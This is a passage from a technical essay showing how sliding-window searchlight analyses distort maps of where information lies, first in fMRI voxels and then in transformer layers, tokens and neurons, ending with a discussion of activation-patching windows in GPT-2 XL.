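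When the neighbouring voxels also carry signal, enlarging the searchlight first raises accuracy by pooling their signal, then lowers it by adding noise. This may explain why detection in the simulated scans described by MRC CBU was best at an intermediate radius. Researchers who borrow that radius should check their voxel size. Nilearn's *Searchlight*, a page in the guide to a widely used Python package, says that the package measures the radius in millimetres and that the 4 mm recommendation came from simulated data with 2 mm voxels. A 4 mm ball holds 33 voxels of that size but only 7 voxels of 3 mm. Including 33 of the larger voxels requires a 6 mm radius.

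Some published maps appear to shrink as the radius grows. *Cross-participant modelling based on joint or disjoint feature selection*, a study of how the brain represents concepts, shows average searchlight maps at radii of 0, 1, 2 and 3. At a radius of 2, fairly widespread areas of the temporal and occipital lobes were sensitive. At a radius of 3, the marked voxels were concentrated in the right middle temporal gyrus, the right cerebellum and the left middle occipital gyrus.

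Dilution could have removed the weaker areas. How the researchers chose which voxels to display could also matter, since the study is about selecting voxels. If a map shows only the 500 highest-scoring centres, the marked area cannot grow. A larger radius gives each strong voxel a wider plateau of high scores, and a few of these plateaus can fill all 500 places. The map would then look more concentrated because of the enlargement that Theorem 3 describes. Theorem 7 applies only to maps with a fixed threshold for accuracy or significance, so these maps are not clear evidence against it.

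### Information outside the marked clusters

Researchers usually take a searchlight map to show where the information is. If it does, the marked voxels should predict the experimental condition better than the unmarked ones. *Looking outside the searchlight* (2012), a workshop paper by the neuroscientist Joset Etzel and colleagues, presents a dataset in which the marked voxels were not clearly better. Etzel and colleagues attribute this to the method's dependence on the searchlight radius, its susceptibility to overfitting, and the assumption that information is present at every spatial scale.

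The problem of scale arises even when the statistics are correct. Suppose a region contains 1,000 voxels, each separating the conditions by 0.1 standard deviations with independent noise. An ideal classifier using one 33-voxel searchlight would be right 61% of the time, so a map with a 65% threshold would leave the region blank. An ideal classifier using all 1,000 voxels would be right 94% of the time. Real classifiers do worse, but the gap remains. With 200 training trials per condition, the simple classifier from the previous example would reach about 58% on the searchlight and 87% on the region. If a small cluster elsewhere just passed the threshold, the map would show only that cluster, even though the blank region as a whole is far more informative.

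This is the opposite of the enlargement problem, and the two can occur on the same map. A map can mark dozens of centres that carry no information because they are near one strongly informative voxel, and miss a thousand weakly informative voxels entirely. Etzel, Zacks and Braver (2013), in *Searchlight analysis*, use schematic drawings and examples from real fMRI datasets to show how a researcher may wrongly identify a cluster as informative or miss informative voxels.

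The blog post *searchlight analysis interpretation*, which Etzel wrote to explain the 2013 paper, gives an example of a study that finds two significant clusters, in regions X and Y, and discusses what these regions contribute to the task. Even if both clusters are informative, the map does not show that they are more informative than other regions, because the analysis compared searchlights with one another and did not compare Y with other regions of its own size. If the researchers repeated the analysis with searchlights that hold as many voxels as cluster Y, the centre of Y would still be informative, but many other places might be too, and some might score higher. The clusters may also depend on the classifier, the distance measure and the statistics used to combine volunteers.

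Etzel and her co-authors don't want researchers to abandon searchlights, but they recommend confirmatory and sensitivity tests as a necessary stage of interpretation. In the study of X and Y, the claim about Y needs a confirmatory test that trains a new classifier on Y's voxels alone and compares it with classifiers trained on equally large groups of voxels elsewhere. The claim that the information is in X and Y *rather than elsewhere* needs a confirmatory test that removes both clusters and checks whether the rest of the brain still predicts the task. A sensitivity test could repeat the map with a different radius or classifier and check whether the same clusters return. Stability alone doesn't settle either claim, because a cluster that returns at every radius might still be one strong voxel with a halo around it.

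### A comparison with a known answer

With real scans, nobody knows which voxels are informative, so it's hard to say how much of a marked area is false. Asadi and colleagues therefore imposed 25% atrophy within a mask of the frontal lobe, which gave them a known truth to test against. They compared the searchlight, their own cluster-growing algorithm, and LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful voxels to zero. The searchlight had the highest rate of false positives, and LASSO had the highest rate of false negatives. Asadi and colleagues attribute the false positives to enlargement around a few highly informative voxels.

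Geometry alone can produce many false positives, even around a solid block of signal. If a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels, each informative by itself, is mapped with a searchlight of radius 3 voxels, then under superset informativeness the map marks all 3,336 centres within 3 voxels of the cube. Of these, 2,336 lie outside the cube, so more than two thirds of the marked centres are false positives. Dilution would trim this border if the signals were weak. The error in the atrophy simulation is therefore in the direction the theorem predicts, although the simulation was not designed to separate the effect of geometry from that of the classifier.

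In the same paper, Asadi and colleagues also compared the methods on real scans of 683 people at rest, 313 with autism and 370 without. They tried searchlight radii from 1 to 10 voxels and kept 3, which performed best. If adding voxels never reduced performance, the largest radius would have done at least as well. Among clusters that scored above 50%, the searchlight's averaged 53.5% and peaked at 57.7%, while the new algorithm's averaged 69.8% and peaked at 73.1%.

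These scores favour the new algorithm partly because it picks voxels that raise the score, while a searchlight includes every voxel in its ball. A fairer comparison used 546 people to find the clusters and train a classifier, then 137 others to test it. The classifier built on the new algorithm's clusters again did better than the one built on searchlights. This is good evidence that flexible clusters predict autism better in these data, but weaker evidence that they mark the right places, since nobody knows where the differences in these brains are. The 50% cut-off is also lenient. If we treat the scores as accuracies, a rule that always guessed "no autism" would get 54%, slightly more than the average searchlight in the comparison.

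### What small searchlights are good for

Dilution limits large searchlights, which is an argument for small ones. Gotsopoulos describes two common ways to reduce the number of voxels a classifier must handle. Researchers can test each voxel separately and keep the best, but this may discard voxels that are informative only in combination. They can also analyse one small area at a time, as a searchlight does, and keep every voxel in it.

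The benefit is clearest when data are scarce. *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* compared searchlights with DeepLight, a deep-learning model that decodes a person's mental state from much more widespread brain activity. DeepLight was generally more accurate, but the searchlight did better on data from ten or fewer people. The paper attributes this to the searchlight's smaller input and fewer parameters, which lower the risk of overfitting. According to the paper, a searchlight should also be more sensitive when the relevant activity is confined to one small region, because each local classifier can adapt to that region.

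Searchlights do badly when the signal is spread out. The same paper points out that a searchlight cannot detect a state that depends on two distant regions in combination. *Multivariate spatial feature selection in fMRI* says that models of whole regions or the whole brain consistently outperform searchlights for diffuse representations, such as those of emotions. But it also says that searchlights are easy to compare, because those on one map usually have the same radius and number of voxels. The researchers in Etzel's hypothetical study lose this advantage when they discuss clusters of different sizes.

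So a searchlight is a reasonable detector of local information. *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* rejects the further claim, made by some researchers, that the map is therefore precise about small regions. Because searchlights overlap, a small informative region either falls below the threshold after correction for the number of tests across the brain, or appears much larger than it is. Group studies commonly smooth the maps before combining volunteers, which spreads the region even further.

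Statistical correction does not remove the enlargement. *An embodied perspective*, a study of memories formed from inside or outside one's own body, used searchlights of 100 voxels and corrected the group map for multiple comparisons. It warns that running so many tests can lead to both false positives and false negatives. Correction limits the false positives, meaning searchlights wrongly reported as informative. But if one voxel makes all 100 searchlights that contain it informative, all 100 results are true, and the correction is not designed to remove them.

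In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say more cautiously that decoding can show whether a brain region contains particular information in a format the decoder can use. In a searchlight analysis, that region is the whole ball.

Using discs on the cortical surface instead of balls can reduce the problem. The cortex is a folded sheet, and two points on opposite sides of a fold may be a few millimetres apart in a straight line but much further apart along the surface. A ball can reach across the fold, so an informative voxel on one side can cause centres on the other to be marked as informative. A disc measured along the surface can do this only if its radius is large enough to go around the fold. A disc also contains fewer units than a ball, 49 against 257 at a radius of 12 mm on a 3 mm grid. Viswanathan and colleagues note that their theorems also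 apply to discs on a surface, so a surface-based map still enlarges informative regions, but by less and only into nearby cortex.

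## Sliding a probe window over layers, tokens and neurons

In principle, the theorem is easier to test on a transformer than on a brain. Researchers can record every activation exactly, run the model on any number of sentences, and widen the window without new scans. But no published study appears to have slid a probe window along a transformer at several widths and compared the maps. The closest studies keep the width fixed, or compare single layers with many layers joined together. Any count of marked centres on such a map is therefore derived from the formulas for units on a line. The derivation assumes superset informativeness and gives the number of centres an ideal probe would mark.

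### Layers

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, a probe can detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural only from the output of layer 12. A layer's output is what it adds to the residual stream, a(l) + m(l). With r = 2, the map marks 5 centres, layers 10 to 14, or 16% of the model. With r = 5, it marks 11 centres, layers 7 to 17, or 34%. Someone who took the wider map literally would conclude that a third of the model deals with grammatical number. The map marks fewer centres when the informative layer is near either end of the model. If that layer is layer 1, for example, the map with r = 5 marks only centres 1 to 6.

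A wider window also gives the probe far more features. If each layer's output has 4,096 entries, joining 11 layers end to end produces 45,056. The simple classifier from the brain examples illustrates how much the extra features can reduce accuracy. Suppose layer 12 separates the two labels by 4 standard deviations along one direction, and every other feature is independent noise.

| Layers in the window | Features | Accuracy with 800 training sentences | Accuracy with 40,000 training sentences |
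|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (r = 0) | 4,096 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 (r = 2) | 20,480 | 77% | 97% |
| 11 (r = 5) | 45,056 | 70% | 96% |

With 800 sentences and a threshold of 80%, the map marks layer 12 at r = 0 and nothing at the larger radii. With 40,000 sentences, it marks 1, 5 and 11 centres at the three radii, as the formula predicts. Probes that penalise large weights would lose less accuracy than this classifier, but as with voxels, the full enlargement appears with more data.

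*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) provides some evidence that joining layers helps real probes. It describes probes trained to predict which number a language model is about to produce, using each of layers 16 to 32 separately and several layers joined together. When the probes predicted the model's single most likely answer, the individual layers differed little, and joining layers improved performance significantly. The dilution in the table was evidently not severe enough there to cancel the benefit. The result supports superset informativeness, but the researchers did not slide the joined block along the model, so it doesn't show what a window map would look like.

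#### The residual stream

Most layer sweeps probe the residual stream instead of the separate layer outputs, and this changes the shape of the map. Whatever layer 12 writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. In the example, a probe can therefore read the label at layer 12 and at all 20 later layers, even without a sliding window.

| Radius | Centres marked, layer outputs | Centres marked, residual stream |
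|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 (1 centre) | 12 to 32 (21 centres) |
| 2 | 10 to 14 (5 centres) | 10 to 32 (23 centres) |
| 5 | 7 to 17 (11 centres) | 7 to 32 (26 centres) |

The window adds proportionally little to the residual-stream map, because the marked stretch is already long and cannot grow past the last layer. All of the growth is at the front, where it is most misleading, because researchers tend to read the first marked layer as the point where the model computes the probed feature. A window of radius r makes that point appear r layers too early. At r = 5, the subject's number would seem to be present by layer 7, although no layer before 12 contains it.

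The researcher can easily remove this error by writing each result at the last layer of its window instead of the middle one. The first marked layer is then 12 at every radius. But if a later layer erased the concept, the map would still mark the first 2r layers after the erasure.

The layer-output map is narrower only if later layers make no use of the concept. Suppose layer 15 uses the subject's number to select a matching verb form. The output of layer 15 then also predicts the label, so the map also marks a stretch around layer 15. The map does not show which of the two layers computed the number and which only used it.

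The same reasoning applies to real accuracy curves, which usually rise and fall gradually. If the extra layers neither help nor hurt, the accuracy of a window centred on layer c is the highest single-layer accuracy between layers c − r and c + r. The window curve is therefore the single-layer curve shifted r layers earlier where accuracy rises and r layers later where it falls. A peak becomes a flat top 2r + 1 layers wide.

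This matters for findings such as those in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which reports on truthfulness probes in seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model. In every size, the best single layer was at 64% to 80% of the model's depth. With 100,000 labelled examples, using that layer instead of the last one reduced the probe's error by between 0.018 and 0.085, so the information becomes somewhat harder to read towards the end of the model but doesn't vanish. If a 32-layer model had its peak at layer 22, a map with a window radius of r = 5 would be flat from layer 17 to layer 27, or from 53% to 84% of the model's depth. That is wider than the range of best layers across all seven models.

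Flat curves also make the choice of "best layer" unreliable. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to track how deeply brackets are nested, and a probe could read the depth almost perfectly from the first layer on. When several layers reach the ceiling, which one the researcher reports depends on the software's tie-breaking rule. Jiang points out that any later measurement at the "best layer" then depends on that rule too. A wide window creates more ties because it flattens every peak.

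Layer numbers can also be wrong because of how a model's software returns its activations. Jiang found that Mamba, a sequence model that is not a transformer, returns its residual stream before adding the current block's output, so the stored vector is one block early. In the middle of the model, this vector differed from the correct one by 31% of its length, and near either end by over 90%. The standard software for GPT-NeoX, a family of transformers, applies an extra normalisation step to the last vector it returns. A numbering error of one layer is as large as the onset shift at r = 1, so it makes sense to rule it out before attributing a shift to the window.

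#### What a window can add

So far, the window has only blurred the residual-stream map. It can also reveal something that no single layer shows. The difference between neighbouring layers of the stream is exactly one layer's output:

x(12) − x(11) = a(12) + m(12).

A linear probe that receives both vectors can compute this difference by giving them opposite weights. Suppose that layer 12 adds +1 for plural and −1 for singular along a direction in which the stream already varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 2. A probe on layer 12 alone is right about 69% of the time. A probe on layers 11 and 12 together can subtract the unrelated variation and be right every time. The noise of two voxels cancelled in the same way in the second simulation by Viswanathan and colleagues.

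Layers 11 and 12 are therefore a joint pair, which marks 2r centres. With r = 2, the map marks layers 10 to 13 at a 90% threshold and layers 10 to 32 at a 60% threshold. The stretch marked at 90% is centred between layers 11 and 12, where the model wrote the label. A single-layer sweep at 90% would mark no layers. It is unclear how often this happens in real models. The gain from joined layers in the number-prediction study might come from such subtraction or from averaging out noise.

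Some ways of combining layers don't allow subtraction. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probe multiplies each layer's vector by a positive weight, adds up the results and applies one linear classifier to the sum. It needs only one extra number per layer, so it avoids the 45,056 features. But it cannot subtract one layer from the next, because all the weights are positive and the layers share a classifier. Kyriakou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted average may miss interactions between layers.

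#### Removing a window

Kyriakou and colleagues also made the nearest thing to a window map of a transformer, but they removed each window from the trained probe instead of probing it alone. They removed three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probe's performance fell. They did this both by setting the three layers' weights to zero and rescaling the rest, and by swapping those layers' contributions between questions. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, with 36. Removing middle layers lowered performance the most, while removing some late layers improved it when the probe had to work in a new language.

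The counting rules still apply to a removal map, but the rule for joint patterns now applies to redundant signals, and vice versa. Suppose a researcher removes each window in turn, trains a new probe on the remaining layers, and marks the centre if the probe fails. Removing any one member of a joint pattern is enough to lose it, so the researcher marks every centre within r of any member. A redundant signal is lost only when the window contains all of its copies. The results for windows of three layers are as follows.

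| Signal | Centres marked when the probe reads only the window | Centres marked when the probe loses the window |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 alone | 3 | 3 |
| Layers 12 and 13, joint | 2 | 4 |
| Layers 12 and 13, redundant | 4 | 2 |
| Layers 12 to 32, redundant | 22 | 0 |

The last row describes a concept that persists in the residual stream. No window of three layers can remove it, so the removal map is blank even though the label is readable in 21 layers. A researcher who doesn't already know how many layers carry the signal needs both maps to tell a joint pair from a redundant one.

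Kyriakou and colleagues did see large effects, partly because they did not train a new probe after each removal. Their map therefore shows which layers the existing probe relies on, which can be very different from what a new probe would need. Jiang deleted the direction that a probe was using, trained a new probe on what remained of the same layer, and recovered the original accuracy in every case tested.

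Kyriakou and colleagues chose windows of three layers because neighbouring layers are largely redundant. To check their map, they repeated the analysis with a probe that gives every layer the same weight. The two probes peaked at the same layers, and the rank correlation between their profiles was at least 0.92 in all eight settings. They conclude that the profile reflects the model's representations rather than an artifact of the learned weights. This is reasonable for the weights, but the comparison is little help in detecting artifacts of the window, because both probes used the same window width and any enlargement it caused would appear in both profiles.

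### Maps of depth without a window

Some recent maps of depth avoid windows but still raise the question of what a marked stretch means. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, wants to replace the single best layer with a zone of layers in which a concept takes shape. Henry collected pairs of texts that do and do not express a concept such as credibility or negation, and ran them through 35 language models. At each layer,

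S(l) = distance between the two groups' average activations ÷ typical spread within the groups.

Henry's software finds the peaks of this curve and cuts the model into concept allocation zones at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks. S(l) uses one layer at a time, so no window enlarges the zones. Henry also smooths the curve over three layers to show how fast it rises and falls, but does not use the smoothed curve to set the boundaries.

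Unlike the marked areas in a searchlight map, the zones have no threshold for membership, and together they cover every layer of the model. For the concept of causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone spans all 48 layers. The width of a zone is the distance between two low points of the curve, whether or not the concept is easy to read between them.

Each zone gets a score instead of a threshold. The score combines the height of the zone's peak, how concentrated the activations are along one direction, and the square root of the zone's share of the model. If the first two factors are equal, a zone that covers the whole model scores twice as much as one that covers a quarter of it. The score is a sensible way to rank broad features of a curve, but a high score is not evidence of a narrow location. Henry says explicitly that a zone does not show where the computation happens and that the score does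 not track causal importance.

Zone maps can show separate zones that a sliding window would merge. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the curve for temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12, and Henry counts two zones. A window of radius 4 would include the first peak when centred anywhere from layer 0 to layer 8, and the second when centred anywhere from layer 8 to layer 16. The valley between the peaks would disappear, and the two zones would look like one long zone.

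The published results warrant caution because the second version of the paper, from August 2026, withdraws or corrects many claims in the first, from May. The average number of zones per concept fell from 3.4 to 2.20. In GPT-2 XL, the peak for credibility moved from layer 29 to layer 45 after Henry rebuilt the dataset. A window would need a radius of at least 16 layers to move a peak that far, so the choice of texts shifted this peak further than a window of any usual size could have.

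The first version also reported that concepts tend to appear in the same order by depth across models. The typical correlation between a model's order and the overall order was 0.47 in that version and 0.05 in the second. Henry notes that the second figure rises to 0.43 if each concept's position is taken from its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone. So how consistent the order looks across models depends largely on how a researcher reduces a curve to a single layer.

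Henry made seven predictions before running the full analysis. In the second version, three are not supported and the other four have no clear verdict. In a larger follow-up study, Henry rates three of the seven as partially supported, including the prediction that abstract concepts have wider zones. The correlation between abstractness and zone width is weak, at about 0.31, and it relies on Henry's own ranking of the concepts by abstractness.

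In a companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry criticises sweeping the layers and reporting the best one, because the layer where a probe best recovers a concept may not be where the model stores it. A probe may do best at some layer only because surface differences between the two sets of texts are most pronounced there.

The paper also reports that the direction separating the two groups of texts rotates across a zone. Across 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine between the directions at the start and end of a zone was 0.285, where 1 means no change and 0 means a right angle. This rotation is compatible with the claim that concepts persist in the residual stream. If the layers in a zone leave the original difference in place and add a new one at right angles to it, the cosine falls to 0.285 once the new difference is about 3.4 times as long as the old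 one. The original signal could still be present as a smaller part of the total difference.

Averaging layers in a window is a problem because the best direction for the classifier changes from layer to layer, so a classifier that fits the first layer may fit the last one badly. If the window concatenates the layers instead, the classifier can use a different direction for each.

Henry's candidate for a special layer was the first one after a zone ends. It gave a more precise probe than the peak layer in 341 of the 493 cases (69%). But when Henry compared it with other layers at a similar depth, it gave the more precise probe in only 263 cases (53%), which is no better than chance. The advantage came from probing later in the model, not from the end of the zone.

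### Tokens

When the window slides along the tokens of a text, each unit is a position, and its values are the vector at that position after a chosen layer. Suppose a text has 20 tokens and only token 8 reveals the label. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token, so only position 8 is informative. A window with r = 2 then marks positions 6 to 10, which matches the formula for a single unit.

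After a few layers, attention can have copied information from token 8 to any later position. If it reaches all of them, a probe on a single position can decode the label anywhere from position 8 to 20. With r = 2, the map also marks positions 6 and 7. In a left-to-right model, the vectors at those two positions cannot depend on token 8, so they contain no information about the label unless the earlier words already predict it.

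The same onset shift could make a model seem to anticipate its own false statements. A researcher might probe for a signal that a false statement is coming and find it two tokens before the statement begins. A centred window of radius 2 can produce that lead as an artifact, because at that position it already includes the statement's first token. A window that ends at the current token avoids this problem.

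Even a probe that reads one position therefore has a kind of window, because the model has already combined information from other positions there. Kyriakou and colleagues rely on this when they probe the last token of a question as a stand-in for the whole question. The same effect occurs in vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes probes that read one patch at a time and predict whether it contains a boundary between objects, or how far away its surface is. Detecting a boundary depends on the contrast with neighbouring patches, which attention can gather within a few layers, while judging distance requires cues from across the image. When such a probe succeeds, that patch's vector contains the information, but the evidence may have come from anywhere in the image.

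Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) guard against this spread in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, which studies how strongly individual tokens match a concept such as joy or an animal. They take their examples of tokens without the concept only from texts or images that do not contain it anywhere. Otherwise, a neutral word near a joyful sentence might pick up joy through attention and be wrongly labeled as lacking it.

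They also found that the signal is much patchier than the human labels suggest. In an image dataset, they set a cut-off that only 2% of the tokens without the concept exceeded. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with the concept exceeded it. A sliding window would therefore cover strong tokens scattered among weak ones. Suppose a text had the same proportions, the strong tokens were scattered at random, and a window passed whenever it held at least one strong token.

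| Window | Marked inside the passage with the concept | Marked in unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 40% | 2% |
| 5 tokens (r = 2) | 92% | 10% |
| 11 tokens (r = 5) | 99.6% | 20% |

The five-token window fills in most of the passage, which may be what the researcher wants. It also marks five times as much unrelated text and extends the passage by up to two tokens at each end. Goldberg and colleagues consider it most useful to know that a few very strong tokens carry the reliable evidence, and the filled-in map hides this. In their tests, detection got worse when they included tokens beyond the strongest 5% to 10%.

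Developers of safety monitors already slide windows over tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a probe that scores every token, averages the scores within each fixed-length window, and uses the highest average as the text's score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes two variants. One uses attention to weight the tokens within each window before taking the maximum. The other combines the window averages with a softmax, which gives high-scoring windows more weight without discarding the others.

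The enlargement is harmless when these probes are used to judge whether a text as a whole is risky. It matters only when somebody highlights the highest-scoring window as the location of the risk. Suppose that one token scores 12, the rest score 0, and the threshold is 2. With windows of 5 tokens, the five windows that include the strong token all average 2.4, so they tie and an arbitrary rule picks one. With windows of 11 tokens, the highest average falls to 1.1 and the text is classified as safe. Averaging therefore limits the growth that a searchlight would show, but it also misses short signals.

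Dilution also affects probes that learn how to weight several tokens. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports that, on Qwen2.5 with 10,000 labelled examples, learning weights over the last few positions reduced the error by 0.025 to 0.046 compared with a probe on the last token alone. With only 100 examples, the last token alone did best. The calculations for voxels and layers suggest the same dependence on the amount of data, although the probe here did not slide and so produced no map.

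A window's boundaries can also be learned instead of set by a fixed radius. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to find false claims in a language model's answers. One probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same factual claim as the one before. Another uses the activations across the whole claim to estimate the probability that it is false. This estimate applies to the whole claim, so it can't be misread as a result about the middle token. However, the learned boundaries can be wrong in ways that simple counting can't predict.

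### Neurons

Layers and tokens at least have a real order. Layer 12 receives the output of layer 11, and moving a word changes the sentence. The neurons inside an MLP have numbers too, but the numbers mean nothing. The MLP computes

m = W₂ f(W₁x + b),

where x is the incoming vector, f is the non-linear function and each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron. Suppose that someone swaps neurons 7 and 900. This means swapping rows 7 and 900 of W₁, the matching entries of b, and columns 7 and 900 of W₂. Every neuron still receives the same input and sends the same output to the same places, so m is unchanged for every possible x.

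The same holds for any reordering. If P is the matrix that performs it, then

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x + b) = W₂ f(W₁x + b).

The first step works because f acts on each number separately, and the second works because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The neurons in a layer of n can therefore be written in n! orders that all give the same function.

A window map over neurons depends on the order in which they are numbered. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, 20 of which are each informative alone, and r = 2. If the 20 neurons are next to one another, the map marks 24 centres in one block. If they are scattered at random, it marks about 96 centres in many small runs. Order matters even more for two neurons that are informative only together. If they are neighbours, the map marks 4 centres, but in a random order there is a 99% chance that they are more than 4 places apart and the map marks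 none.

A run of five marked neurons therefore doesn't correspond to any region of the network. A single informative neuron produces such a run wherever a reordering puts it, except in the first two or last two positions. The map at r = 0 is the only one in which reordering moves the marks but never changes their number.

#### Searchlights on an artificial network

In *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, Cox and Rogers (2021) tested searchlights on the units of an artificial neural network far simpler than a transformer. They wanted to know how well brain-imaging methods find information when the right answer is known. Their network learned to reproduce 72 patterns, half from category A and half from category B. They trained it ten times from different random starting weights and treated the results as ten volunteers. They added random noise to each unit's activation to simulate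 a voxel.

Some of the input and output units were informative on their own because each was slightly more active for one category. A group of hidden units encoded the categories in a distributed way. The pattern across the group was reliable, but an individual unit might favour A in one network and B in another. Other units responded to the patterns without encoding the category, or did nothing relevant.

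Cox and Rogers then arranged the hidden units in two ways without changing any connections. In the localised layout, units of the same type sat together, in the same place in every network. In the dispersed layout, four regions each held a mixture of types, and they shuffled the order within each region for every network. They slid searchlights with radii from 3 to 14 units along both layouts, trained a support vector machine on each searchlight, and tested whether the average accuracy across the ten networks exceeded chance.

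The best radius was 7. At that radius, the searchlight revealed almost all of the distributed hidden units and half of the informative input and output units in the localised layout, but it missed the distributed units in the dispersed layout. The two layouts had the same connections, so the maps differed only because of where the researchers had placed the units. The largest searchlights obscured the distributed units even in the localised layout. This fits the dilution described earlier, since each classifier had only 72 patterns for training and testing.

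The experiment supports the reordering argument, but it combines two causes of failure. Dispersing the informative units meant that one searchlight held fewer of them. Because the units were also shuffled separately in each network, position 20 might hold an informative unit in one network and an irrelevant one in the next. Averaging across networks at each position would then weaken the signal even if some searchlights had detected it. A researcher who maps a single transformer faces only the first problem, but comparing neuron 20 across ten separately trained transformers adds the second.

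Cox and Rogers also tried a classifier that uses all the units at once, with a penalty that mildly favours choosing units from the same neighbourhood. It found almost all of the distributed units in both layouts. This classifier can still select units that are far apart when position doesn't help, whereas a searchlight can only use units within its radius.

#### Giving neurons a place

One of two ways to make a neighbourhood of neurons meaningful is to train the network with a spatial layout from the start. In a topographic network, each unit has a fixed position on a line or a sheet, and training adds a penalty when nearby units behave differently. Reordering the units would still leave the network's outputs unchanged, but it would increase the penalty, so the layout is no longer arbitrary. Nearby units tend to respond alike, and a marked patch can correspond to a real cluster.

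A topographic network makes the map meaningful, but the window still enlarges clusters, so the map's borders are not accurate. Neighbouring neurons respond alike, which makes their signals largely redundant, and redundant signals produce the largest marked areas. When the neurons lie on a sheet, the earlier counts for discs apply.

The other way is to ignore position and define neighbours by their behaviour. Kumar and colleagues did this for voxels, using existing brain scans of volunteers watching an episode of the television series *Sherlock*. They used data from half of the episode to place every voxel in a 200-dimensional space where voxels with similar responses lie close together. Each functional searchlight consisted of the 342 nearest voxels in that space, wherever they were in the brain. The other half served as test data.

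Kumar and colleagues compared the best 1% of functional searchlights with the best 1% of ordinary ones. The functional searchlights matched the internal activity of an image-recognition network about 5% better and that of a speech and music network about 8% better. When predicting scene descriptions, their improvement over chance was 94% larger. The method also performed about 13% better on a more standard task with six categories of images. In simulations, its advantage was greatest when the signal was scattered across the brain.

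The same approach would work for neurons. A researcher could record each neuron's activation over thousands of texts and treat two neurons as close if their activations rise and fall together. Reordering the neurons would not change their activations, so the distances and the map would be the same for all n! orders.

The enlargement would remain but be harder to see. Kumar and colleagues report that the voxels in their best functional searchlights were spread more widely over the brain than those in the best ordinary searchlights. The method itself produces part of this spread, because if one voxel makes a searchlight informative, the other 341 are displayed with it, and they may be anywhere in the brain. The better scores and the simulations are stronger evidence than this spread that the information is scattered.

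The size of the enlargement also becomes harder to predict. Theorem 3 relies on distance being symmetric, but nearest-neighbour lists are not symmetric. An unusual neuron may be among the 342 nearest to a typical neuron even though the typical neuron is not among the 342 nearest to it. Every searchlight holds 342 neurons, so the average neuron still belongs to 342 searchlights, but one that resembles many others may belong to thousands, and an isolated one may belong only to its own. A neuron that is informative alone marks the centre of every searchlight it belongs to, so the number of marked centres could be anywhere from one to thousands.

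## What happens when windows of layers are patched

The measurements closest to a window probe map come from experiments in which researchers slid a window along a transformer's layers, sometimes at several widths, and changed the activations inside it instead of training probes on them. A successful intervention shows that a layer affects the model's output, while a successful probe shows only that the layer contains some information. Because a layer can contain information without affecting the output, these experiments give direct evidence about windows but only indirect evidence about probes.

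### Causal tracing

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to look for the layers where language models recall facts. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher stores its activations and the probability it gives to "Seattle".
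2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the tokens that name the subject, here the Space Needle. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
3. In the patched run, the noise stays, but the researcher restores some activations to their clean values. The tracing effect is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" compared with the corrupted run.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) show this example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, with a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Repeating the third run for every layer and token maps where restoration helps.

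Restoring the whole residual stream at one token and layer can have a large effect, but an MLP's output is only one of many additions to that stream. Meng and colleagues therefore restored ten neighbouring MLP layers at a time and plotted the recovery at the window's centre. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses windows of ten, on the grounds that a single layer contributes too little to recover the answer.

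Patching a window of layers is the searchlight method with MLP outputs as the units and recovery of the answer as the test. Papers on tracing give the number of layers in the window instead of the radius, so a window of 5 layers has r = 2.

### Three window sizes in GPT-2 XL

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined how much the window contributes to the peak on such a map. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in sliding windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. For comparison, they restored each layer alone and added up the effects of the layers in each window. With windows of five, for example, the comparison value at layer 4 is the sum of the separate effects of layers 2 to 6.

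When Zhang and Nanda used noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original work, the window map's peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed map's for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, respectively. The single-layer map had only a weak peak, at layer 15. With other combinations of window size, measure and corruption, the window map's peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed map's. They conclude that sliding windows tend to amplify weak localization.

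The type of corruption made an even larger difference. Instead of adding noise, a researcher can swap the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. At every window size, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. With windows of five layers, the clear peak near layer 16 nearly disappeared when the subject was swapped. Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps because noise may push a model into states it never encountered in training, though they don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

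They advise researchers to patch single layers first and to try windows only if the individual effects are small. Any result from a window applies to the window as a whole.

### Spread and non-additivity

It is tempting to read 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 as measurements of the searchlight artifact, but they measure something else. If e(l) is the effect of restoring layer l alone, the summed map at centre c is

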